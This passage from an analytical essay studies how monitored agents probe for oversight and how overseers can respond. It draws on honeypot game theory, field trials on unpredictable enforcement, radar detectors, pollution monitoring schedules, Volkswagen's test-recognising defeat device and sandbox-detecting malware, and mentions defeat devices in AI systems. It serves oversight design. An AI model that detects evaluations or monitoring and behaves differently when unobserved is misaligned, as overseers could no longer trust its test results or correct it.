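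One model computes the best strategies for a network with five real servers, worth 1 to 4 each, and up to five honeypots. The defender should randomise how valuable its honeypots look, but rarely imitate the least valuable servers. If it always makes them look as valuable as possible, honeypots after the first add almost no protection. In another version, the attacker gets three probes, which correctly identify 90% of real servers and 70% of honeypots. The defender should then imitate the most valuable servers more often than it would without probes. Adding honeypots still reduces the attacker's expected gain.

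Real machines usually can't change their appearance to suit the defender, because their activity depends on the work they do. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the defender choose only whether the decoys look busy or quiet. If there are few decoys, they all look busy and the attacker attacks everything. Once the share of decoys passes a first threshold, the attacker spares some busy machines but still attacks every quiet one. Above a second threshold, it leaves the quiet ones alone too. If an attack on a busy machine gains 10 when the machine is real and loses 90 when it is a decoy, and half of the real machines are busy, the first threshold is only about 5%. At that point decoys make up 10% of the busy machines, so the expected gain from attacking a busy machine is zero.

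### When real systems should look like decoys

A defender can make real systems look like decoys instead of improving its decoys. In the three-option game, this raises the probe's false-alarm rate, while a better decoy raises the probe's miss rate. Either change lowers the required monitoring rate, and the two work better together. With k = 2 and a penalty of 90, a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 together lower the required monitoring rate from 80% to 21%. Decoy radar causes false alarms by setting off drivers' detectors where there is no speed check.

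Rowe and colleagues use the term "fake honeypot" for a real machine that imitates a decoy. To make one, a defender could plant the names of known monitoring tools, slow down some responses, or leave suspiciously few files on the machine. In one of their examples, an attacker needs a minute to survey a machine and 30 minutes to take it over, and values a honeypot a fifth as much as an ordinary machine. If the attacker thinks the machine has a 50% chance of being a honeypot, it should give up when it has more than about 18 minutes of work left.

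This works only while fake honeypots are uncommon. If they make up 10% of machines, it is worth the attacker's time to test whether an apparent honeypot is fake only if the test takes less than about 26 seconds, and Rowe and colleagues doubt that anyone could devise a test that fast. If they make up half of all machines, testing is worthwhile. The defender should therefore plant clues that are quick to find but slow to disprove. Even if attackers learn to ignore these clues, the defender benefits, because attackers will also ignore them on real honeypots.

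Deception may give the defender only a modest advantage. *Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) describes a game with one real machine and one fake one, in which the defender can alter a feature of either. When both changes cost the same, the defender gains only a little from deception.

### Objections to treating probing as guilt

The most obvious objection is that honest agents need to explore. If the overseer punishes every probe it notices and sets qM at 5, honest agents that probe on 10% of occasions lose 0.5 per occasion on average and receive 94% of the penalties. They may also stop looking for faults, including ones the overseer would want them to find, whenever the search is worth less than 5 to them.

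The overseer can reduce this problem by giving agents a permitted way to probe. Agents could ask for access, or record their reason before inspecting something. If this cut undeclared probing by honest agents from 10% to 1%, an undeclared probe would indicate a 38% chance of bad intent instead of 6%. Agents that intend a violation could also declare their probes and invent a reason, but the overseer could then check what they said.

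Punishment can also lead the agent to probe in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose a noisy probe costs the agent 2 and the overseer notices it half the time, while a quiet probe costs 4 and the overseer notices it one time in 20. At a 30% monitoring rate, a penalty of 10 would deter the noisy probe. But the quiet one would cost only 4.5 including the expected penalty, so the agent would switch to it. The overseer would then see 90% fewer probes, although the agent would be probing as often as before. Sanchirico describes a similar problem with punishing people for hiding evidence, which gives those who still do it more reason to hide that too. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* finds that punishing some kinds of avoidance may fail to reduce avoidance overall or improve deterrence of the main offence, so it may be better to leave some avoidance unpunished.

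This can happen without any planning by the agents. If the overseer dismisses every agent it catches probing, then after ten occasions only 0.1% of the agents that probe noisily remain, compared with 60% of those that probe quietly. An overseer that judged its policy by the number of probes it noticed would think it had almost eliminated probing.

Still, the penalty of 10 raises the agent's smallest possible loss from probing from 2 to 4.5, even with the quiet probe. This lowers the monitoring rate needed for full compliance from 80% to 55%. Punishment therefore helps in this example, but the overseer can't judge its success by the number of probes it notices. The overseer could instead plant some probes itself and count how many its detectors find.

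Another objection is that an agent that recognises a trap can avoid it and look innocent. If the overseer sets traps only when it is monitoring, the agent also learns that it is being monitored. The overseer can keep the agent from learning this by setting traps on unmonitored occasions as well.

The overseer can disclose that it uses traps. Rowe and colleagues suggest that defenders could scare off some attackers by spreading stories about fake honeypots, even if they had none. As with the monitoring rate, the agent can know the policy as long as it doesn't know where the policy applies. Disclosure may even protect honest agents by giving them a reason to stay away from resources they don't need.

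Touching a trap doesn't prove that the agent would have gone on to commit a violation, either. The agent may have been curious, or may have wanted to know whether an action would have real consequences before taking it. The 86% depends on how often honest agents touch traps, which the overseer has to measure in its own setting.

### Punishing, investigating and monitoring more closely

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what the overseer does with it, and punishment requires the strongest evidence. If the overseer thinks that punishing an honest agent is ten times as bad as failing to punish an agent that intends to violate the rules, it should punish only when the chance of bad intent is above 10/11, or 91%. The chance is below this threshold even when the agent touches the trap.

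Suspicion can make mistaken punishment more likely. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) models a powerful player that receives an unreliable signal, which a rival may be able to jam, of whether the rival has secretly done something harmful. The more likely the powerful player thinks jamming is, the more readily it punishes. This discourages the harmful act but also leads to more punishment of innocent rivals, and both sides can end up worse off. When the signal is more accurate, the powerful player punishes less and both sides do better. An overseer that suspects agents of secretly probing faces a similar temptation to punish on weak evidence, and would do better to improve the evidence.

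An investigation can provide that improvement. Suppose one costs 20, clears 90% of honest agents and never clears an intending violator. If it doesn't clear an agent that touched the trap, the chance that the agent has bad intent rises from 86% to 98%, which is enough to justify punishment. For an agent that made an ordinary probe, the chance rises only from 6% to 38%. Investigating every flagged agent in the earlier table would cost about 23 per intending violator with the trap and 350 with ordinary probes.

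Extra monitoring requires the least evidence, because a mistake only wastes a check and does little harm to an honest agent. If a check costs 2 and prevents a harm of 40, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 5%. An ordinary probe implies a 6% chance that the agent intends a violation, which is just enough to justify a check, provided that such an agent would act at the next opportunity.

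Suppose the overseer normally monitors 30% of occasions, notices one probe in ten, and then monitors all of the agent's next ten occasions. If the agent probes on every ordinary occasion and complies without probing during full monitoring, it spends half its time under full monitoring, and its violation rate falls from 70% to 35%. An honest agent that probes on one ordinary occasion in ten spends only 9% of its time under full monitoring.

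The extra monitoring halves the harm but doesn't deter probing. The agent still earns 5 on each ordinary occasion and loses nothing during full monitoring except the chance to violate, so it is better off than if it always complied. To make probing unprofitable, the overseer would still need a penalty averaging 50 for each probe it notices. If investigations confirm half of those probes and the overseer punishes only the confirmed ones, each penalty has to be 100.

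## Experiments with people who can learn about enforcement

Researchers in India and Chile have run large field trials that randomly varied how predictable enforcement was. People learned the overseer's monitoring policy mainly by encountering it, and they were not offered the chance to pay to find out about a particular check. The trials are therefore better tests of what happens when agents learn where and when an overseer tends to look than of the three-option game. In laboratory experiments, participants have been able to pay to look, but those games had no rule to break.

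### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) worked with police in Rajasthan, India, who had hardly enforced the drink-driving law before. Surveyors visited control areas on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on only seven.

The trial covered 223 police stations, 40 in a 2010 pilot and 183 in 2011. The local police chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, as far as possible on the day of the week the chief thought best. Another 72 stations rotated among the three places on random days, and 76 held no checkpoints. The researchers also randomized whether stations held one, two or three checkpoints a week, and whether they continued for one month or as many as three. Rotation didn't add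 checkpoints, so each place in a rotation got about a third as many as the single place used by a fixed station. Police impounded drunk drivers' vehicles, and the drivers usually also paid a fine of 2,000 rupees (about $50).

Across all stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% over the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes these declines to rotation, but in the results section they are the average for fixed and rotating stations together. The table uses the paper's regression estimates to show fixed and rotating stations separately.

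| | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (not significant) | −35% (p < 0.003) | 0.013 |
| Night deaths | −22% (not significant) | −36% (p < 0.08) | 0.49 |

The case for rotation therefore depends on the results for accidents. The estimates for deaths are too noisy to distinguish the two policies, or to rule out that fixed checkpoints saved lives.

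The number of drunk drivers caught suggests that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints. The average checkpoint caught about 1.3 drunk drivers. At fixed sites, this number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, and stations that held an extra checkpoint each week caught about 0.5 fewer drivers per night. At rotating sites, neither the passing weeks nor the extra checkpoints made much difference. Accidents in the area as a whole had not clearly fallen, so a police chief who saw only the falling catch at a fixed site might have overestimated the decline in drink-driving. The falling catch is a milder version of the misleadingly clean record that a perfect probe produces.

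Sober drivers may also have avoided the police. In areas with two rotating checkpoints a week, the number of cars and motorcycles on the main road fell by about a third, although drunk drivers probably made up only 2–3% of traffic. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that unlicensed drivers also stayed away, or that people disliked the delays.

In the week after the campaign, the researchers asked every station, including the controls, to hold one more checkpoint at the second-ranked place. Rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than control stations. Fixed stations, which had never checked that road, caught about 32% fewer than the controls, although this average is not statistically significant by itself and only 109 stations held the final check. It seems that a checkpoint on one road could make drunk drivers wary of another road rather than push them onto it.

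### How the drivers learned

To explain this pattern, Banerjee and colleagues treat drink-driving as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler choosing among slot machines can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each night, a potential drunk driver chooses one of the three roads or stays at home, where he is safe but learns nothing about the police.

The driver estimates how likely it is that a crackdown is under way and, if one is, how likely each road is to have a checkpoint. The expected loss from a trip is the product of these two probabilities and the loss from meeting the police. The driver also values what the trip would reveal, and so may try a road that seems slightly too risky for tonight's trip alone. An attacker who watches an airport and decides when to stop makes a similar calculation, but the driver risks arrest with every observation.

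A driver who meets a checkpoint knows that a crackdown is on, but becomes less certain of this as time passes. The researchers estimate that drivers thought a crackdown had about a 21% chance of ending on any given night. The morning after a checkpoint, the driver would put the chance that the crackdown was still running at 79%. After ten nights at home, that would fall to about 10%, and the driver would be tempted to go out again. It would fall faster if the driver made a trip and met no police.

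Before the campaign, according to the estimates, drivers expected a crackdown to put police on the main road on 14.5% of nights, on the second road on 11.9% and on the third on 6.2%. A single trip could overturn their beliefs about the first and third roads, but they were as confident about the second as if they had already driven it on about eight nights of a crackdown. This would explain why fixed checkpoints on the main road also kept drunk drivers off the second road. Drivers thought the third road was safer and that one trip would be enough to find out, so they tried it and found no police.

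These estimates are less solid than the trial itself. The estimate of eight nights has a standard error of about ten, and the researchers fitted the model to the same campaign it is meant to explain, with no other enforcement to test it on.

The model also leaves out the most obvious probe, driving the route sober first or asking someone who has. Banerjee and colleagues assume that scouting isn't worth the effort, and they check this indirectly. Suppose each potential offender drives drunk one night in ten. If people learn about a checkpoint only by meeting it while drunk, only about a tenth of those who would otherwise drive drunk tonight will have met last night's checkpoint, so accidents should fall gradually as more people meet the police. If friends and sober drivers spread the news, accidents should drop sharply the next night. The researchers found no sharp drop over the following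 three days.

I put only moderate weight on this test. An average station had about one night accident a month, so a modest drop would be easy to miss. The test also can't detect drivers who scout the road at seven and drive home drunk at nine. They learn where that night's checkpoint is, which is much more useful than knowing where the previous night's was.

### What drivers should know in advance

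The researchers used the model to find the best way to spend 20 checkpoints per station over at most 120 days.

| Drivers' initial beliefs | Police announce the start | Best length | Share on main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | Over 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

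Drivers in the first two rows expect any crackdown to end within days and hardly expect police on the third road, so the police need a long campaign to correct these beliefs. Drivers in the last two rows already know how long campaigns last and how the police divide their time among the roads, so the police only have to show that a campaign has started. This supports the theoretical argument for letting agents see the monitoring policy. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the estimated cost of meeting the police, whose standard error is almost as large as the estimate.

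Banerjee and colleagues compare the last row to what many American police forces do, which is often to publish the exact place and hours of a checkpoint. The comparison seems wrong to me. The simulated drivers know that a campaign is running and how often police check each road, but they don't know where tonight's checkpoint is. Drivers who read a published address learn the location without having to search and can take another road, so the 100% result is weak evidence about this kind of announcement.

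### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Some vendors in the Chilean trial could learn the day and market of the next inspection. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets. Vendors move between these markets in groups called circuits, which visit each market on fixed days of the week.

For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak persuaded the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, to let them design its inspections for September 2015. The agency sent inspectors to 83 of the 106 circuits in the study. In 39 of these, inspectors kept to a fixed weekly schedule. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random from week to week without changing the number of visits. They also randomly assigned 49 circuits to one visit a week and the other 34 to about two. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost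 the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

The study measured success with 29 mystery shoppers rather than inspection records, because vendors had a strong reason to obey the ban when inspectors were present. The shoppers looked like ordinary customers and tried to buy hake, even from stalls that displayed none. They made about 900 visits during the ban and didn't know which circuits the agency was inspecting.

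The next table shows the change in the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake in any form, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign. That share fell by 36 percentage points even in those circuits, so the table shows reductions beyond that decline.

| Inspection schedule | Additional change in stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 points (not significant) |
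| Unpredictable | −19.2 points |
| About twice a week | −7.0 points (not significant) |
| Once a week | −16.2 points (borderline significant) |

Unpredictable inspections outperformed predictable ones by 13 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). A vendor who knows that inspectors come on Tuesday mornings knows almost exactly when he is being monitored, without having to test for it, and can sell hake for the rest of the week.

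Some vendors seemed to do this. In the second half of the month, vendors who had met inspectors in several markets on different weekdays cut their sales by 9 points more than vendors who had the same number of visits but all in one market on one weekday. Individual vendors also sold more hake in the markets and on the weekdays where they hadn't met an inspector. This last finding is weaker evidence because the agency, not the researchers, chose which markets in each circuit to visit.

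Unpredictable inspections were also more cost-effective, although the agency had to keep inspectors on call for longer. The researchers estimated that unpredictable inspections cost $4.51 per hake saved and predictable ones cost $13.11.

### Why frequent inspections may have taught vendors faster

More surprisingly, visiting vendors twice as often appeared to prevent fewer sales. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit makes the vendor expect more visits, which discourages sales, but also shows the vendor what inspectors overlook.

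Vendors learned two main tricks. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it.

Suppose a sale earns 10, the fine is 100 and hiding the fish costs 1. After two visits, a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance of an inspection and that an inspector would find hidden fish 70% of the time. A hidden sale is then worth 10 − 1 − 14 = −5, so the vendor complies. After four visits, the vendor thinks inspections are more likely, at 30%, but has also learned where inspectors don't look, so the chance that they would find the fish is down to 20%. The same sale is now worth 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. With two visits a week, the vendor reaches this point after a fortnight. With one, it takes almost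 the whole ban. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the trial.)

The vendors' behaviour broadly fits this account. By the last week, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. After a fourth visit, virtually every vendor who still sold it was doing one or the other. The two inspection frequencies also had similar effects early in the month, but their effects differed later.

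But the difference between them over the whole month could easily be chance (p = 0.28). In the researchers' simulation, frequent inspections do better at first, because vendors quickly realise that inspections are common. They then do worse for a while, but do better again once vendors have no more tricks to learn. The trial is therefore weak evidence for inspecting less often, and only in a short campaign against vendors who are new to inspections.

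Learning the weekly schedule let vendors know when to comply, while learning the tricks let them break the rule in front of an inspector. The difference matters because, as with Heyes's polluting firms, more thorough inspections would help only against the tricks. The mystery shoppers found hidden hake by asking for it, so the inspectors could presumably have done better by sending someone in plain clothes or by refusing to accept the story about August.

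The tricks reduced the benefit of inspections. Averaged over all schedules, inspections without the information campaign cut the share of stalls that openly sold fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

Vendors also seem to have learned from each other. In uninspected circuits within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid hake or claimed it was frozen, compared with none in uninspected circuits further away. The Rajasthan researchers found no sign that news of checkpoints spread, but market vendors may have more chance to share information than motorists do.

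The information campaign avoided most of these difficulties because it reduced the gain from violating. The agency used letters to households, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. Where it ran the campaign without inspections, the share of stalls selling hake fell by about 13 percentage points more than in the control circuits, and no vendors hid their fish or passed it off as frozen. The campaign cost $4.98 per hake saved. The following year, the government expanded the campaign rather than the inspections because it expected vendors to eventually find ways around the inspections too.

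### Paying to observe in the laboratory

The drivers and vendors picked up information as a by-product of breaking the law or being inspected, but a laboratory experiment can charge for it explicitly. *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) did this for the leader-and-follower games described earlier. Commitment kept its value when the fee for observing was low but not when it was high.

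This contradicts the version of the theory in which any fee destroys the leader's advantage, but agrees with the version in which the leader is slightly unpredictable. In the earlier example with two firms, seeing the leader's output is worth at most about 0.67 to the follower, whatever the follower believes, so a higher fee eliminates the leader's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment on Bagwell's case, where observation is free but noisy. The experiment used four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with different signal quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

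Both experiments are mildly encouraging for an overseer that promises a monitoring rate, because they suggest that the promise can influence agents even if checking the promise costs a little or the evidence is imperfect. They are less informative about an agent that already knows the rate and wants to find out whether it is being monitored today.

Experimenters could test the three-option game directly by telling subjects the monitoring rate, so that they had no policy left to learn, and then offering to sell them a look at whether each round is monitored. If the look is accurate and cheap, the earlier calculations imply that subjects who care only about money should violate as often with a heavy penalty as with a moderate one. If the heavier penalty did reduce violations, the size of the reduction would show how much penalties still deter people who can buy an accurate look.

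## Drivers and firms observed when they can tell they are being checked

Drivers who buy radar detectors are a closer match than anyone in the field trials to an agent that pays to find out whether it is being monitored. A detector is a radio receiver tuned to police radar frequencies, and it warns the driver early enough to slow down. The driver pays once and uses it on every trip, so each check soon costs very little. The detector misses officers who follow a car or time it between two points, and garage-door openers can set it off when no police are nearby.

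### Radar detectors

Drivers slow down when they detect police radar, but speed up again soon afterwards. When researchers exposed a whole stream of traffic to radar, the share of vehicles travelling more than 10 mph over the limit fell from 42% to 28%, then rose to 38% a mile later. About 45% of the speeding vehicles had radar detectors. These vehicles slowed by roughly 15% when the radar reached them and regained nearly half of the lost speed within the next mile.

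This behaviour distorts the speeds that police measure. Pezoldt and Brackett (1987) tested by how much in *The Influence of Radar Detectors on Texas Highway Traffic Speeds*. They sent two unmarked cars along more than 1,000 miles of highway, about five miles apart. Both cars measured oncoming traffic with radar retuned so that detectors couldn't pick it up, and the second also transmitted an ordinary police signal. Where the limit was 55 mph, the share of trucks going above 65 fell from 16.5% without the police signal to 5.5% with it. An officer using ordinary radar would therefore have recorded about a third of the trucks that normally went above 65. Passenger vehicles reacted less, with the share above 70 mph falling from 4.3% to 2.8%.

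Not all of these drivers had paid for the information. Pezoldt and Brackett point out that some may have slowed because the vehicle in front braked, or because a detector user had reported the radar over Citizens Band (CB) radio.

In *The Impact of Radar Detectors on Highway Traffic Safety* (1988), the same researchers, Pezoldt and Brackett, repeated the exercise with more than 30,000 vehicles in four states and found similar slowing on most of the fastest highways. On Ohio's 65 mph interstates, however, 40% of cars exceeded the limit when there was detectable radar, compared with 36% when there wasn't. Radar presumably didn't make anyone speed up, so the two samples probably differed in some other way, even though the survey cars passed only minutes apart. Differences of a few percentage points on a single type of road therefore don't mean much.

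None of this establishes that detectors make people drive faster, because people who like speeding may be the ones who buy them. In the three-option game, a detector's effect depends on what the driver would have done without it. If enforcement is frequent enough to deter a driver who has no detector, the detector leads to new violations. If enforcement is too rare to deter that driver, they would have sped everywhere, and the detector slightly reduces speeding because they slow down near the police.

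Advocates of detectors say the devices help drivers regulate their speed. In the second case they would be right, but the benefit is tiny if police are rarely present. Pezoldt and Brackett also argue that detectors do harm when they are silent. Police forces try to make drivers think enforcement is more common than it is, and a driver with a silent detector can infer that there is probably none on that stretch of road.

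A proper test would randomly give detectors to half of a group of drivers who had never used one, then compare the two halves. Pezoldt and Brackett considered this but thought it would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

Comparing places with different laws is easier but less conclusive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Maryland, where radar detectors were legal, with Virginia, where they were banned. According to Pezoldt and Brackett, detectable radar affected speeds somewhat less in Virginia, as one would expect if the ban had reduced the number of detectors. But the same proportion of speeding vehicles in both states reacted to the radar as though they had a detector.

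A ban, like the penalty for probing described earlier, depends on the police noticing detectors. Some officers told Pezoldt and Brackett that enforcement of the bans was very ineffective. Others thought bans reduced detector use in cars but hardly at all in commercial trucks. Much of the traffic in a small state also comes from places where detectors are legal. The researchers found no useful data on speeds before and after a ban, and without such data nobody can separate the effect of Virginia's law from other differences between the two states.

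### Radar signals with no police behind them

An overseer can also exploit the detectors by transmitting police frequencies from unattended boxes. Only drivers with detectors notice these false alarms. In the model, false alarms discourage probing without any penalty.

*Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (Pigman, Agent and colleagues, 1987) describes Kentucky's test of radar transmitters on a steep, winding section of Interstate 75 with an unusually high accident rate. An observer beside the road noted which vehicles had a visible radar detector while a machine recorded their speeds. The transmitters were on for some sessions and off for others.

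| | Transmitters off | Transmitters on |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 mph, with detector | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Over 65 mph, without detector | 27.7% | about 27% |
| Average speed, with detector | 64.6 mph | 62.6 mph |
| Average speed, without detector | 63.6 mph | 63.5 mph |

This is the most convincing evidence in the radar literature that drivers respond to their detectors' alerts. Weather or traffic would have affected both groups, but only the drivers with detectors slowed down when the transmitters were on, and they then drove more slowly than the drivers without detectors. The observations ran from September to November, months after most of the transmitters had gone into service, so drivers had not learned to ignore them.

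The transmitters had only a modest effect on traffic as a whole because just 11% of cars and 42% of trucks had detectors. Pigman and colleagues estimate that the transmitters reduced the number of vehicles going at least 15 mph over the limit by about 900 a day at one site and 350 at another. Average speeds fell by less than 2 mph.

No one knows whether the transmitters prevented accidents. Accidents fell after Kentucky installed the first units, but that same summer the state also diverted through trucks from that stretch of road. The federal report to Congress, issued with the study as the Kentucky Transportation Research Program's *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (1988), concluded that nobody could measure the safety benefit there for several years and recommended ending the project.

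Experiments at roadworks suggest that radar decoys slow drivers only while they think police might be present. In *Speed Reduction Effects of Drone Radar in Rural Interstate Work Zones*, Benekohal, Resende and Zhao (1992) initially found that speeds fell by 8–10 mph within an hour of switching on one unattended radar gun, though they warn against treating this exploratory result as typical. In a test lasting a few hours, one gun had no useful effect once drivers knew it was a decoy. With two guns, drivers were again unsure whether police were present, and trucks slowed by 3–6 mph and cars by 3 mph throughout a three-hour test.

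An overseer can use only a limited number of decoys. Suppose police cover 2% of stretches of road, and speeding has the usual gain of 10 and penalty of 90. Once decoys cover more than about 18% of the remaining stretches, fewer than one alarm in ten comes from a real officer, and drivers do better by ignoring alarms. The police would then catch speeders again, because nobody would slow down for an alarm, but a 2% monitoring rate is too low to deter anyone. An overseer therefore needs more real enforcement to use more decoys.

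Pezoldt and Brackett note that a driver using a detector has to trust both its alarm and its silence. Decoys make the alarm less trustworthy, but a driver who hears nothing can still be fairly sure that no radar is operating. To make the silence less trustworthy too, police would have to use methods that detectors miss, such as following cars or switching the radar on only when a car is already in range.

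Drivers may also remove the decoys. In Texas, Pezoldt and Brackett placed 18 small transmitters along ten miles of rural road. The next day, trucks were almost 3 mph slower inside the signal area than outside it, while cars showed no significant difference. When the researchers returned two days later for a second survey, all 18 transmitters were gone, including some that were hard to see and reach. The researchers presumed that one or more detector users had taken them.

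False alarms can also be dangerous when drivers react suddenly. *Effect of Radar Transmissions on Traffic Operations at Highway Work Zones* (Ullman, 1991) found that decoy radar signals had only a small effect on average speeds, though the effect was slightly larger for trucks and for vehicles approaching at more than 65 mph. But severe braking that brought vehicles into conflict may have become more common. The drivers most likely to respond to a decoy are also driving fast enough for hard braking to be dangerous.

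### Pollution monitoring on a published schedule

American counties can look up when the federal government will measure their air, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a calendar for the coming year. Many of its monitors for fine particles run only once every six days. A monitor costs about $21,000 a year to run on this schedule, compared with $41,000 to run daily, because staff have to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory.

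Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite measurements of atmospheric particles to see what happens on the other five days. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed level through the unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

This design is much stronger than the comparison of Maryland with Virginia. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain a dip every sixth day. Zou also found no dip at sites with daily monitoring or at monitors for pollutants without a legal limit, where nobody had a reason to create one. At 490 sites that stopped six-day monitoring, the gap had been about 2.1%, and it closed because pollution rose on what would have been the monitored days. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution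 on those days rather than moving it to others.

A gap of 1.6% is small for agents that know every monitored day in advance. But two of the three particle standards use three-year averages, so one bad reading often causes no violation. Cutting pollution for a day also costs money, and a county well below the limit gains nothing by it, while one near the limit has a much stronger incentive. Zou found a gap of more than 7% when the previous month's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual standard, and no gap when pollution was far below it.

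This also helps identify who was responsible. Factories know the schedule, but they don't usually see last month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they also stand to lose money if a county fails the standard, because the EPA can block highway funding. They can also ask the public to drive less by issuing air-quality warnings. In records from 346 cities and other areas, the chance of a new warning was about 10% higher on monitored days. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

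There were too few warnings to account for the whole gap, and the satellite data can't identify who cut their emissions or why. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and could more easily move production between days. But this is a correlation across counties, and Zou did not observe any factory changing its output to fit the monitoring schedule.

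More frequent monitoring seems to narrow the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. At sites with measurements every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. This may be partly because a polluter would have to cut back twice as often as with measurements every sixth day to keep the readings low. But the EPA tends to monitor more often where pollution is worse, so these sites differ from the others in more than their schedule.

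If the EPA drew up random monitoring dates at the start of the year, local agencies would need to know them so that someone could change the filters, and Zou doubts that the dates would stay hidden from polluters. Random dates also wouldn't stop agencies that run their own monitors from failing to take measurements. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

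### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen also had free information about how regulators would check its cars, but to use it, the company had to pay for software that could recognise the test procedure while it was happening. In a standard emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The procedure was public so that different laboratories would get comparable results.

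The legal term for such software is "defeat device". *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the European Union's definition, which covers any part of the design that senses temperature, vehicle speed, engine speed, gear or similar conditions to change how the emission controls work. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), which argues that AI systems can contain the same mechanism, identifies steering and timing as the typical clues that a car is being tested. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but the driver has no need to steer, and the speeds follow a known timetable. When the software detected a test, it switched the engine to a cleaner setting.

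Like Greyball, Volkswagen's software could be used repeatedly to detect checks, but its mistakes were expensive. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), Volkswagen told customers in 2014 that a software update would fix the cause of certain warranty claims. Prosecutors alleged that the update actually made the software use the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more accurately. One purpose was to reduce stress on the emission controls, probably by cutting the time that cars spent in the clean setting during ordinary driving. If so, Volkswagen was paying to reduce false alarms, which made its cars comply when nobody was checking.

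The probe's effect is clearer here than with radar detectors. A driver without a detector might speed anyway, but a manufacturer can't sell a car that fails the certification test. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet's report on a criminal complaint, engineers began work on the software after realising that they couldn't design a diesel engine to meet the American standards due in 2007. Without the software, the manufacturer would have had to find another engineering solution or give up selling the car in the United States.

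Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The charges described by the U.S. Department of Justice included destroying documents, so the company had tried to hide the violation as well as recognise when its cars were being tested.

Regulators couldn't have exposed the cheating by repeating the official tests. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) traces the scandal to the use of a single, precisely defined test. Many countries have since replaced the old European driving cycle, but software can recognise a new fixed cycle too.

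Changing the test slightly can reveal the problem. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes driving a diesel car through two altered versions of the old cycle, with speeds always within 15 km/h of the original run. One version raised nitrogen oxide emissions by about 24 milligrams per kilometre, and the other by 404, to 3.24 times the level in the standard test. Such a jump is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that software recognised the standard test, because a different pattern of acceleration can also change emissions.

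*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) reports that the European Union also added emissions tests in real driving. On the road, the steering wheel moves and the speeds follow no fixed schedule, so software can no longer recognise a test by a still wheel or a set pattern of speeds. Investigators still have to attach measuring equipment to the car, and software that could sense the equipment could use it to recognise a test.

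The Volkswagen case can't show how common such software was, because a manufacturer whose software was never discovered would look the same in the official records as one that complied. An estimate would need on-road measurements from a broad sample of cars, including models nobody suspected.

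## Computer security: malware that tests for analysis and attackers that test for honeypots

Malicious software, or malware, often checks its surroundings for much the same reason that Volkswagen's engine software did. Antivirus companies run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what they do and keeps them from harming real systems. If a program does something harmful there, the company updates its products to block it. A program that detects the sandbox can avoid doing anything harmful until it reaches a real victim's computer.

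In terms of the three-option game, each computer that runs the program is an occasion, and the sandboxes are the monitored occasions. A check takes a fraction of a second, and malware authors can copy its code from public collections, so the probing cost is close to zero. The penalty is large because a company that analyses one copy can block the program on every computer it protects. If the check were also accurate, monitoring would deter attackers only if almost every computer were a sandbox.

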